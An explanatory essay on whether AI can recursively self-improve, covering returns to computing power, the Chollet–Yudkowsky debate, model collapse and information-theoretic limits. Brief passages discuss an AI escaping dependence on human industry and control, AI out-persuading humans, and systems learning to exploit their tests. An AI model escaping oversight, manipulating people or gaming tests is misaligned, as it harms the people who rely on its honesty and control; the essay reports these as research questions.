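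The paper compares this with starting over many times and keeping the best result, which gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in attempts. If one person makes ten attempts and another makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the person with ten attempts wins with odds of 10 to 1, which is a difference of 400 points on the Elo scale. An agent that gains less than this by continuing would do better to start again.

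One experiment comes closer to recursive self-improvement, because the agents' task was to train other AI models. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) compares a basic agent with one that learned from its earlier runs and used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens. Each extra point took about 0.9 million tokens on a set of programming problems and 3.7 million on school mathematics. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, the second agent used about 14 million extra tokens and gained one more correct answer, which could have been luck. It used those tokens to refine its original strategy when it needed a different one.

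That result supports Thorstad, since more computing power did not lead the agent to a better idea. But it comes from one kind of agent, which kept working in the same way, and a more capable model might have chosen a better strategy at the start.

### Forecasting chaotic systems

Logarithmic returns also appear when people try to predict a chaotic system, in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. If an error doubles every D days, a forecast stays useful for

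T = D × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1°F, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 3.2°F. This takes five doublings, so the forecast is good for ten days. Measurements ten times as precise extend it to about 17 days, and measurements a thousand times as precise extend it to about 30. Each tenfold improvement in precision therefore adds less than a week.

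Better measurements help only if the computer model has boxes small enough to represent them, and boxes a tenth of the size in each direction take about a thousand times as much computation. Forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different starting points to see how far the results diverge, which can multiply the computation by another 50 to 100. The real atmosphere is harder to predict than my example suggests, because errors in small features such as individual storms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems.

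No amount of intelligence removes this limit. Ord mentions chaotic systems among the reasons even a perfect reasoner would not be all-knowing, and adds that other agents may be just as hard to predict. This is a good objection to stories in which a superintelligence foresees everything years ahead. It matters much less for whether AI can speed up AI research, because researchers can build a new design and test whether it works.

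Someone who can't predict a system may still be able to control it. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, who hoped to predict the stable processes in nature and control the unstable ones. Small pushes have large effects in a chaotic system, so frequent small corrections can sometimes keep it on course without a long-range forecast. This works for many machines, but nobody has yet controlled the weather this way.

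### "Linear" depends on the scale

The Elo ratings that make progress in chess look linear are themselves logarithms. The underlying measure, which statisticians call Bradley–Terry strength, gives each player a number such that the ratio between two players' numbers is the odds of one beating the other. In terms of the Elo rating R,

strength = 10^(R/400)

A player with 400 more Elo points is therefore ten times as strong. Ord points out that by this measure of strength, the same chess programs have improved exponentially. Thompson and colleagues found an average gain of 37.6 Elo points a year, or a 24% annual increase in strength.

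Returns to computing power also diminish far less when measured in strength instead of Elo. Ten times as much computing power adds 242 Elo points to a chess program, which makes it about four times as strong, so its returns still diminish. An agent that makes many attempts and keeps the best becomes exactly ten times as strong with ten times as many attempts, so its returns in strength don't diminish at all, even though they are logarithmic in Elo.

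This gives Thorstad the exponentially rising measure he asked for, at least for chess. He could fairly reply that he asked for a measure of intelligence, and that nobody has shown that quadrupling a program's odds of winning makes it four times as intelligent. But the same doubt applies to Elo, and neither scale measures the ability to design AI.

The choice of scale can also make progress look too impressive. Suppose a machine sorts 90% of parcels correctly, then 99%, then 99.9%. Its accuracy rises by 9 percentage points and then by 0.9, but the average number of parcels it handles per mistake rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If it made no mistakes, this number would be infinite, although the machine would still only be sorting parcels.

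Ord compares this with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a given reliability. These horizons have grown exponentially or perhaps faster, so they are another candidate for the measure Thorstad wanted. But Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model could do the kinds of task in METR's tests without fail. The model might still lack creativity or need far more data than a person to learn something new.

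If a quantity becomes infinite at a particular moment, so does its logarithm. Sceptics and proponents can therefore agree on whether a model predicts such a moment even when they disagree about whether progress is linear or exponential. But that settles little about the slower explosions that people actually worry about.

### What a rating gap can buy

We can avoid some of these problems by asking what an advantage achieves in practice. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose highest rating was about 2882, with the chess program Komodo, which had a rating of 3358 in 2016. The gap is 476 points, or about a sixth of Carlsen's rating. Yet the Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of

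1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) = 0.94

If Komodo won each game with a probability of 94%, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. This figure is approximate, because it ignores draws and because humans and programs are rated largely in separate competitions. Still, it shows that an improvement that looks modest on a graph can leave the best human player with almost no chance.

At 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a program would also need about 93 times as much to gain 476 points. That would take about 14 years if chess programs' computing power grew at its historical rate of 38% a year. The next 476 points would help much less against the same opponent, raising the expected score from 94% to 99.6%. So Gwern's example shows that a machine can beat humans decisively despite logarithmic returns, but it doesn't show that the machine could reach that level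 quickly.

### Better judgement instead of deeper search

A chess program can also improve without looking further ahead. It evaluates the position at the end of each line of moves, and more accurate evaluations make it play better at the same depth. It can also get better at selecting which moves to explore, so that it wastes less of its search on bad ones.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, relied heavily on this kind of judgement, which it learned by playing against itself. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, so its advantage clearly did not come from searching through more moves. The comparison somewhat overstates that advantage, because judging a position with a neural network takes far more computation than Stockfish's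 method did, and AlphaZero ran on specialised chips after training that required a great deal of computation.

Extra hardware makes a chess program stronger, but better judgement makes it stronger with any given amount of computing power. Thompson and colleagues estimate that an idea that adds 500 Elo points has the same effect as multiplying computing power by 116. They also cite research showing that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power.

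A sceptic can reply that the new curve is still logarithmic, since AlphaZero also searches and doubling its thinking time helps it less and less. To keep improving quickly, an AI would have to keep finding new ideas as valuable as the last. If ideas get harder to find, whether that stops the loop or only slows it depends on how fast the AI's own research ability grows. More search doesn't reliably produce valuable ideas, as shown by the agents that used 14 million tokens refining the wrong strategy. But we can't judge how fast a field can advance from the returns to search alone, because the largest jumps in efficiency in chess came from programs that needed less search.

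## What does it mean to say that intelligence is bound to its environment?

François Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, rests mainly on the idea that intelligence comes from a whole system of brain, body, tools and society. It drew a long reply from Yudkowsky, a short and unfriendly reaction from Aaronson, and a more sympathetic one from the computer scientist Boaz Barak.

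### Chollet's argument

Chollet's reasoning, as MIRI's reply and Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quote it, comes down to six claims:

1. Intelligence is situational. A brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, so nobody can make a "brain in jar" arbitrarily intelligent.
2. A brain without the right body and upbringing does little. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild can no longer acquire language when they return.
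3. Circumstances limit achievement more than brainpower does. Otherwise people with very high IQs would solve the great outstanding problems and take over the world.
4. Most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. One scientist's thinking may matter little more to the whole process than a single transistor matters to a chip.
5. No single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. Civilisation may manage it, but the resulting AI will be no more able than one of us to design a greater one.
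6. Civilisation already improves itself, and AI will join this process without changing its character. Whenever one part of the system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.

Chollet also used the no-free-lunch theorem to support the first claim and the record of science to support the last. Aaronson called his use of the theorem "not a promising sign".

Intelligence could depend on its environment and still grow explosively, if better thinking can improve that environment or if AIs can work together as people do. The general point that brains don't work in isolation is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion, and Chollet also needs his claims about circumstances and single brains.

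### Bodies and upbringing

Yudkowsky agrees that no mind can solve problems independently of its environment, and says he knows of no major writer on his side who thinks otherwise. He thinks the important questions are how much experience a mind needs and how long it takes to get it. He expects that people could learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console with simple controls, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes. An AI that needed three days to master an octopus's body would still depend on experience, but the delay would hardly matter.

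He explains the feral children by comparing culture with light. Human vision doesn't develop properly in a child who sees nothing in the early years, because it evolved where light was always present. Children have likewise always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could manage without them. A designer might still be able to build one, just as people build wheels although animals never evolved them. The recorded cases are also few, and many of the children had suffered severe neglect, so it is hard to isolate the effect of missing culture.

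Yudkowsky uses the game of Go as a direct counterexample. Human players learn from knowledge built up over centuries, which even the most talented person couldn't reinvent alone. The program AlphaGo started from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and reached a level far above any human after playing against itself for three days.

Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so AlphaGo Zero could give itself unlimited practice with perfect feedback. Most of science offers nothing like that, which is a reason why a machine couldn't overtake human reasoning the way AlphaGo Zero overtook human Go players, though Yudkowsky sees no such reason. Today's language models also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they fit Chollet's view of culture better than AlphaGo Zero does.

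### What very high IQ achieves

Chollet's claim about IQ is the easiest to check. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, agrees on the blog Windows on Theory that the people who most influenced history typically didn't do it through intelligence alone. He mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 and spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs.

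A single case proves little, but psychologists have followed large groups of gifted children for decades, and the most famous of these studies supports Chollet. Lewis Terman began it in California in 1921, with about 1,500 children who had very high IQs. Many had successful careers, but none won a Nobel Prize. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman had tested as boys and turned down, both later won one.

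The later Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth supports him much less. Its founders gave 12- and 13-year-olds a university entrance exam, which let them tell the exceptionally gifted from the merely gifted. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed up 320 people who had scored among the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13. By age 38, 44% of them had doctorates, far more than in the general population. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets, Lubinski and colleagues, 2010) found that, within the top 1%, people in the highest quarter went on to publish more research and obtain more patents than those in the lowest quarter.

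So extra ability makes a difference even at the top of the human range, although none of these people took over the world. Some of the difference may come from opportunity, since high scores also give people access to better schools and better-connected teachers.

Both sides cite Albert Einstein as an example. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet described Einstein's success as a genius meeting a big problem at the right time. He thinks many equally intelligent people never meet such a problem. Flo Crivello, a blogger who says AI is outside his expertise, draws the opposite lesson. He argues that plenty of professors in 1905 had more time, better libraries and better colleagues than Einstein, who discovered special relativity while working as a patent clerk. The two accounts are compatible, because the physics of 1905 made the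 discovery possible for many people, and Einstein's ability helps explain why he was the one who made it.

A more basic problem with the IQ argument is that humans differ too little from one another to show what a much greater intelligence could do. Comparing faster and slower cars in city traffic likewise wouldn't show how quickly a helicopter could cross town. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times as large as other people's or ten thousand times as fast. Yudkowsky also argues from genetics that complex mental machinery must be nearly the same in everyone, and that gifted people have at most a slightly better-tuned version of it. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half of the population had each one, only (½)¹⁰ of people, or 1 in 1,024, would have all ten, so natural selection would have little chance to favour the combination.

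Yudkowsky therefore returns to his comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Someone who studied only chimpanzees would find that the cleverest ones have barely more power over their surroundings than the rest, and would never guess what humans can do.

Chollet reasonably answers that people had roughly modern brains for many thousands of years before anyone built a rocket, so culture must account for a large part of the gap. But chimpanzees can't use that culture. In the twentieth century several researchers raised chimpanzees in human homes, and the animals learned some words or signs but nothing close to a full language. The brain and the culture seem to multiply each other's effects, so a better brain could get more out of the same culture.

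### Is thinking the bottleneck?

Chollet wrote that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky found this startling. If AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast as they do now, but used ordinary computers and couldn't run new experiments in physics or biology, he would expect progress to become perhaps 50 times as fast. If instead the computers became 1,000 times as fast and the researchers stayed the same, he would expect progress to become at most 5 times as fast.

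A simple formula makes the disagreement clearer. Let w be the share of research time that now goes on things other than thinking, such as waiting for computers, experiments or other people. If thinking becomes s times as fast and nothing else changes, then

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

| Time not spent thinking (w) | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.5 | 48 |
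| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Yudkowsky's guess of 50 implies that w is about 2%. Chollet's sentence makes sense only if w is close to 100%. Neither had measured w. If it is 20%, even infinitely fast thinkers can speed up research at most fivefold. In that case, Chollet is right that an improvement to one part of a system soon runs into the limits of another, but a fivefold speed-up of AI research would still be an enormous change.

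The formula also assumes that researchers keep working in the same way. Yudkowsky expects very fast thinkers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. He adds that people are good at getting around shortages in general, or the world economy would have stopped growing long ago. Chollet partly agrees, saying in another interview clip, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, that one can "absolutely accelerate any problem-solving process", but that a new bottleneck usually keeps the acceleration from becoming explosive.

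Salaries are some evidence that skilled thinking is scarce. Crivello points out that AI companies were already offering good researchers packages worth millions of dollars, which would be strange if skilled thinking weren't a bottleneck. But these companies also spend vast sums on chips, so it can't be the only bottleneck.

To support his claim about single brains, Chollet counts the billions of people who have lived without designing a greater intelligence alone as billions of failed trials. But almost none of them tried, and nearly all of them lived before computers existed. Crivello's main objection is that nobody expects there to be only one AI, since an AI's owners could run a million copies of it.

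Copies of an AI system may also cooperate better than people do. Crivello reports that the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines used about a megawatt of power, as much as 50,000 human brains at 20 watts each, and he doubts that 50,000 people playing together would have matched it. When 1.2 million people shared control of one Pokémon game over the internet, they took 394 hours to finish it, while a child playing alone needs about 25. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. People lose much of their combined brainpower because they can share thoughts only by talking and writing. AI systems could share them faster, although a million copies of one program would tend to have the same blind spots.

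Chollet's point about civilisation can also be used against his conclusion. If a large number of ordinary brains with good tools can eventually build superhuman AI, then a larger and faster population of artificial researchers with the same tools should be able to build the next version sooner. Barak makes nearly the same argument, that simulating even average people would speed up discovery if there were more of them and they ran faster.

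Barak nevertheless expects progress to come mainly from better tools, as when computer simulations help physicists and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Unlike Chollet, he argues that this loop is already accelerating. He also disagrees with the essay's title, and accepts that people have a real chance of creating a technology that destroys them. But he sees no benefit in calling computer systems a new species, and would rather test whether their behaviour stays within set limits, as with any other software.

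### An environment made of software

For a person, the environment Chollet describes consists of a body, a childhood and a society. A program that does AI research instead needs the results of earlier research, which are mostly in digital form, and computers on which to write and test code. It doesn't need hands for this work, and it has already been trained on much of civilisation's written record. Each generation of people also has to start from nothing and study for twenty years or more, whereas a copied program starts with everything the original had learned.

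Chollet himself has described what a culture for machines might look like. In a 2025 chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he imagines AI systems that build programs out of reusable parts and keep the parts in a shared library. Once one system had solved a problem, every other system could use the solution, which would make them "constantly self-improving". He expects such systems to produce new models with little or no human involvement. In 2017 he argued that tools and shared knowledge make people intelligent, and the AI systems he imagines would have both.

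A program still can't provide everything AI research needs. Factories have to make the chips, and somebody has to pay for them. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) suggests that it may be some time before an AI can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. But the article warns against guessing which jobs AI can't do, since designing new algorithms seemed to be one of them until AlphaEvolve began doing it.

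Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently capable AI could escape its dependence on human industry. If it could work out which protein has a desired shape, he suggests, it could build its own biological machinery and then whatever else physics allows. Developments since 2017 make this look too quick, because scientists now have software that designs new proteins but still depend on suppliers, laboratories and long rounds of testing to make and use them. Chollet's argument is therefore fairly strong for self-improvement that needs new chips or materials, but much weaker for improvements to software, where most of the relevant environment is already inside the computer.

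### Intelligence as efficiency

Two years after the essay, Chollet proposed a more exact definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, wanted researchers to be able to compare AI systems with one another and with people. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account three things:

- its priors, meaning the knowledge it starts with
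- its experience, meaning what it has seen or practised since
- the generalisation difficulty, meaning how much the new tasks differ from the ones it already knows.

Suppose two chess programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same rating, one after 100 practice games and the other after a million. They are equally skilled, but by this definition the first is far more intelligent.

The definition still treats intelligence as relative to a range of tasks. But it separates the learner from its circumstances, a separation that made no sense according to the 2017 essay. If researchers can give a person and a machine the same information and compare how much each learns from it, the machine could turn out to learn more.

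An intelligence explosion, though, requires systems that are good at AI research, however much practice they needed to become good at it. In the blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a programmer agrees with Chollet that current AI systems need too much training data and that people learn from far less. A program that had to read a million papers to learn what a student learns from a hundred would be unintelligent by Chollet's definition, but it could still do the research afterwards, and so could all its copies.

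Chollet designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI to measure this kind of intelligence with unfamiliar puzzles. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved 76% of the puzzles in the first version at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet called this the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model, but compared the method to cracking a code with a supercomputer.

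The third version, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, Chollet said that models could not work out these games because they relied on memorised patterns. That was fair at the time, when the best model scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard version of the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet had already said that even a near-perfect score wouldn't mean human-level intelligence, because each game takes only minutes to learn, while a person goes on learning for decades.

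### What Chollet thinks now

In the same interview Chollet said that "a human is generally intelligent", whereas in 2017 he had written that general intelligence doesn't exist. He has apparently also changed his mind about timing. In the 2017 essay he wrote of superhuman AIs "developed collectively over centuries". According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of a podcast from March 2026, he now expects artificial general intelligence by about 2030 and wants his new laboratory to take humans out of the loop of continuous improvement. The summary may get details wrong, but the last point agrees with his textbook.

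Chollet still rejects an explosion. The textbook chapter dismisses the "singularitarian robot apocalypse" as "pure fantasy" and leaves the argument for elsewhere. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, he wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because further improvement is marginal after a certain point. He thinks intelligent people are not quite at the bound yet. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes him as adding that people can also get most of machines' advantages in speed and memory from external tools.

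Chollet is right to mock the idea of an AI with an IQ of 10,000. An IQ score shows where someone ranks among other people. A score of 200 already corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, so scores far above that have no clear meaning.

He is also right that there is a limit to how efficiently anything can learn. Suppose someone wants to estimate how often a nearly fair coin lands heads. After n flips, the typical error is about 0.5/√n, so they need around 2,500 flips to reduce it to one percentage point. Greater intelligence doesn't lower that number, because each flip provides information that the others don't.

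It doesn't follow that people are close to the bound in general. Towell accepts that they are close to it in learning efficiency, citing the fact that people did better than AI systems on Chollet's puzzles. But this compares people with the machines of the time, and both could be far below the optimum. Nobody has measured how far a human scientist is from the best possible use of the evidence. The ideal Towell has in mind, Solomonoff induction, considers every program that could have produced the data, and no real computer can carry it out.

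A bound on efficiency also doesn't stop other quantities from growing. A machine that learns no more from each coin flip than we do could still flip a thousand coins at once, or work out that another experiment would be more informative. Chollet answers that people can use tools to do the same. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can still think about only a few at a time and may miss a pattern that involves them all. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from the interactions between all its parts.

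One could count AlphaFold as a tool that has made human biologists more capable, and Chollet probably would. By the same standard, an AI that designed better AI would also be a tool, but it could still produce an intelligence explosion, particularly if people no longer understood its designs well enough to contribute to them.

### How much room is there above human level?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who are sceptical of superintelligence, make a related claim about particular skills in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that machines are far better than people at chess, but think that few real-world tasks leave so much room to improve on human performance. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, especially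 when compared with people working in teams with simple tools.

The evidence on persuasion now goes against Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, and one preprint doesn't settle the matter. Still, canvassers are trained to persuade, and a nearly threefold advantage over them is hard to reconcile with a ceiling just above human ability.

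Their claim about forecasting has better theoretical support. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. If an event really has a probability p and someone forecasts q, their expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Lower scores are better. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and one who says 60% expects 0.22. Most of the score comes from the first term, which no skill can remove. However, p depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who read every local newspaper might find that the chance was 95%, and then the best expected score would fall to about 0.05. So the room for improvement above human level depends on how much useful information people overlook, and a machine that can read almost everything might find a good deal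 of it.

In Metaculus's *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* (2025), a team of professional forecasters clearly beat the best forecasting bots. This doesn't show whether the professionals were near the ceiling. To show that they were, Narayanan and Kapoor would need the bots to catch up with the professionals and then stop improving.

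## Can a system improve itself without new information from outside?

Chollet's claim that intelligence needs an environment has a more exact counterpart in information theory, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing data can't add information about the source of the data. An AI that learns only from its own output therefore seems unable to discover anything new about the world.

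### The data processing inequality

The mutual information I(W; X) measures, in bits, how much X reveals about W. Suppose that W is a coin flip and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report X carries about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. A second person, who hears only the report, repeats it with 90% accuracy. This version, Y, matches the coin 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. A more careful listener could have preserved all 0.53 bits, but nobody could have increased them without another look at the coin. In general, if Y depends on W only through X, then

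I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

This is the data processing inequality, and it holds for every method of processing, however clever.

The argument against closed self-improvement applies the same reasoning to the world instead of a coin. A model learns from data the world produces and writes new text, and its successor learns from that text. If the successor has no other contact with the world, it can't contain more information about the world than the first model did, and neither can later generations trained the same way.

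### Zenil's proof and its exceptions

A sceptic at King's College London, Hector Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, turned this argument into a model of repeated training. Let P be the true distribution of the data and Q_t the distribution that the model of generation t has learned. The next model trains on the mixture

αP + (1 − α)Q_t

where α is the share of the training signal that comes from outside. With unlimited samples and perfect learning, the next model reproduces this mixture exactly. If α stays at 10%, the original error shrinks by a tenth each generation and falls below 10% of its starting size after 22 generations. If α is zero, each model is an exact copy of the last, so nothing improves.

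Real training uses finite samples, which makes the closed loop worse. Suppose a model has learned only how often each word occurs, and its successor trains on 100 words of the first model's output. A word with a frequency of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in that sample. If it doesn't appear, neither the successor nor any later model ever uses it. Small errors in the estimated frequencies also accumulate as a random walk, because no outside data corrects them.

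Zenil first argued that the system must degenerate if α shrinks towards zero, and that α does shrink this way in stories about an increasingly autonomous AI. A later version of the paper corrects the first claim as too strong, because the total influence of outside information over time matters more than its share at any moment. With perfect learning, for example, outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero but still remove the original error completely in the long run, whereas shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it in place forever.

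Zenil also allows exceptions that matter a great deal for AI research. The outside signal can come from sources other than human writing. A model can time its code on a real computer, submit a proof to a proof checker, measure the result of an experiment or play a game with fixed rules. He accepts that a highly autonomous system could keep doing these things without people, and his theorems would not apply to it.

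A small experiment in the later version shows the difference, using learning programs that had to work out the hidden rules behind sequences of bits. Those that trained only on their own predictions ended with 54% accuracy, little better than guessing, and found the exact rule in 2% of cases. Those that could check randomly chosen predictions against the true rule reached 99% accuracy and found the exact rule in 88% of cases. Programs that chose which predictions to check found the rule every time and needed fewer rounds. All three groups fit all the evidence they had accepted, so the first group had no internal sign that it was failing.

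Zenil's result is a sound objection to the idea that a language model could become superintelligent just by training on whatever it writes. It does not rule out most of the ways companies use AI to improve AI. He recommends adding a search for short programs that explain the data, a method he helped develop, but he accepts that a neural network might learn to do the same job itself.

### Model collapse

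"Model collapse" is the decline of models that train on the output of earlier models. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) traces its systematic study to Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who described two stages in 2024. First, errors accumulate and the model drifts from the true distribution. Then rare events disappear for good. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, meaning data produced by other models.

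Whether models get worse when trained on other models' output depends largely on whether the original data is kept. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a dataset as large as the original to help train the next one. Error on test stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the researchers added them to all the earlier data. The models had between 9 and 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

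GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier models, wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. So the original data can be machine-written and still keep the loop stable, as long as they come from outside the loop.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues calculated why accumulating data helps a statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship. The batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its random errors add about 1/i² to the squared error. These contributions have a finite sum. The table shows the approximate error as a multiple of the first model's error. In the middle column, each generation discards the old data but produces a larger synthetic dataset than the previous generation did.

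| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger datasets | Keep all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

More synthetic data can therefore slow the decline, but keeping the old data stops it. Results for other kinds of model were more mixed. When image models trained on accumulated pictures of faces, their error still rose slowly, and they lost details such as glasses.

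Researchers also disagree about how much real data is enough. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), keeping even 1% changes the qualitative picture, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed shares don't stop collapse. Both may be right. If each generation adds the same amount of random error, Zenil's equation for drift gives a long-run squared error of

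1 / (1 − (1 − α)²)

times the error that one generation adds. This is about 1.3 when half the data are real, 5.3 when 10% are, and 50 when 1% are. A 1% share stops the error from growing forever but leaves the model far from the truth.

An intelligence explosion also requires much more than avoiding collapse. Old data can keep a successor from getting worse, but some further process has to make it better.

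### Why self-play works

AlphaZero used such a process to learn chess by playing against itself. In each training game, its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search looked ahead to choose among them. When the game ended, the rules determined the result. The network then learned to predict both that result and the moves the search had preferred. A better network made the next search better, and the cycle continued.

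AlphaZero generated all of its own training data, but the rules of the game, not its evaluations, determined who won. If it overvalued its queen, it lost games it had predicted it would win, and training corrected the error.

AlphaZero does not violate the data processing inequality, because the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position. It had all the information it needed from the start and lacked only the computation to use it. Similarly, someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can work out, without any further facts, that perfect play leads to a draw. The same calculation for chess is far too long for any computer, so AlphaZero had to learn an approximation.

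### Information for a learner with limited computing power

Standard information theory has no good way to describe what AlphaZero gained, because it ignores how much computation is needed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that takes this into account. The paper is about machine learning in general and doesn't argue for or against an intelligence explosion.

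Take some data X and consider every program P that can predict X within a time limit T. Choose the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of extra bits needed to specify the data given the program. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the data's epiplexity, and they call the second term the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with limited time can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that learner.

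A long list of coin flips has almost no epiplexity because no program can predict it, and a million zeros have almost none because a very short program can. Data have much more epiplexity when a learner has to build a long program to predict them, as seems to be the case with English text.

Computation can increase both quantities. Finzi and colleagues tested this with rows of 64 cells, each black or white. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so eight yes/no entries specify the whole rule. The researchers applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted almost perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they found no pattern in the last row and made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power and extracted a good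 deal of structure.

For a learner with unlimited computing power, none of these datasets would contain more information than the starting row and the rule, but a real learner can learn far more from some of them than from others. This difference gives a precise account of how AlphaZero could learn so much from a page of rules. The result for rule 30 also shows that extra computation can produce data that no practical learner benefits from.

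Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful elsewhere. They also prove only that data with modest amounts of epiplexity exist, so the case for large amounts rests on experiments. But in a later version of his paper, Zenil accepts the main point that more computation can reveal useful consequences of facts a system already has.

Much of AI research resembles chess in this respect. Once researchers fix the code, the data, the random settings and the hardware's behaviour, computation alone determines how a training run turns out. An AI could therefore discover which design learns best from existing data without gathering any new facts about the world. It couldn't discover the side effects of an untested drug that way, unless they followed from facts already in its data.

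### Computability and self-modification

A related argument holds that a system can't leave its computability class, the set of problems it could solve with unlimited time and memory, by revising itself. This is true of ordinary programs. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A program can't escape this limit by rewriting itself, because an ordinary computer can run the original program and all its rewrites as one long computation.

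The argument doesn't limit speed or skill, though, and an intelligence explosion requires only improvements in those. An untrained chess program that could eventually search the whole game can belong to the same class as one that plays like AlphaZero. So can a program that needs a century to design a chip and one that needs an hour.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change to a program, whether the change is an improvement. Like NP-hardness, this limit concerns the worst case, and engineers only need to find some changes that pass a good test. They treat sustained self-improvement as possible in principle, but suggest that a system may first need an adequate description of its own workings, which today's models don't appear to have. That requirement is plausible for a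 model that edits itself, but less so for one that trains a successor from scratch, since human researchers build models they don't fully understand.

### Which parts of AI research can an AI check?

Self-improvement depends on how well a system can distinguish better results from worse ones. The main tasks in AI research differ widely in this.

| Task | Available check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
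| Speeding up code | Run it, time it and compare the output | Tests can miss rare errors |
| Proving theorems | A proof checker | The formal statement may be the wrong one |
| Improving training methods | Train a model and measure its error on new data | Large trials are expensive |
| Raising general ability | Benchmarks and human or AI judges | A system can learn to exploit the test |
| Choosing research directions | Later results | The answer may take years |

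The survey by Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement worked best with formal checkers and worst when models relied on their own judgement. It cites earlier work in which language models largely failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. In a study of literary translation with nine models, revision mostly improved fluency and style, and improved faithfulness to the original less reliably.

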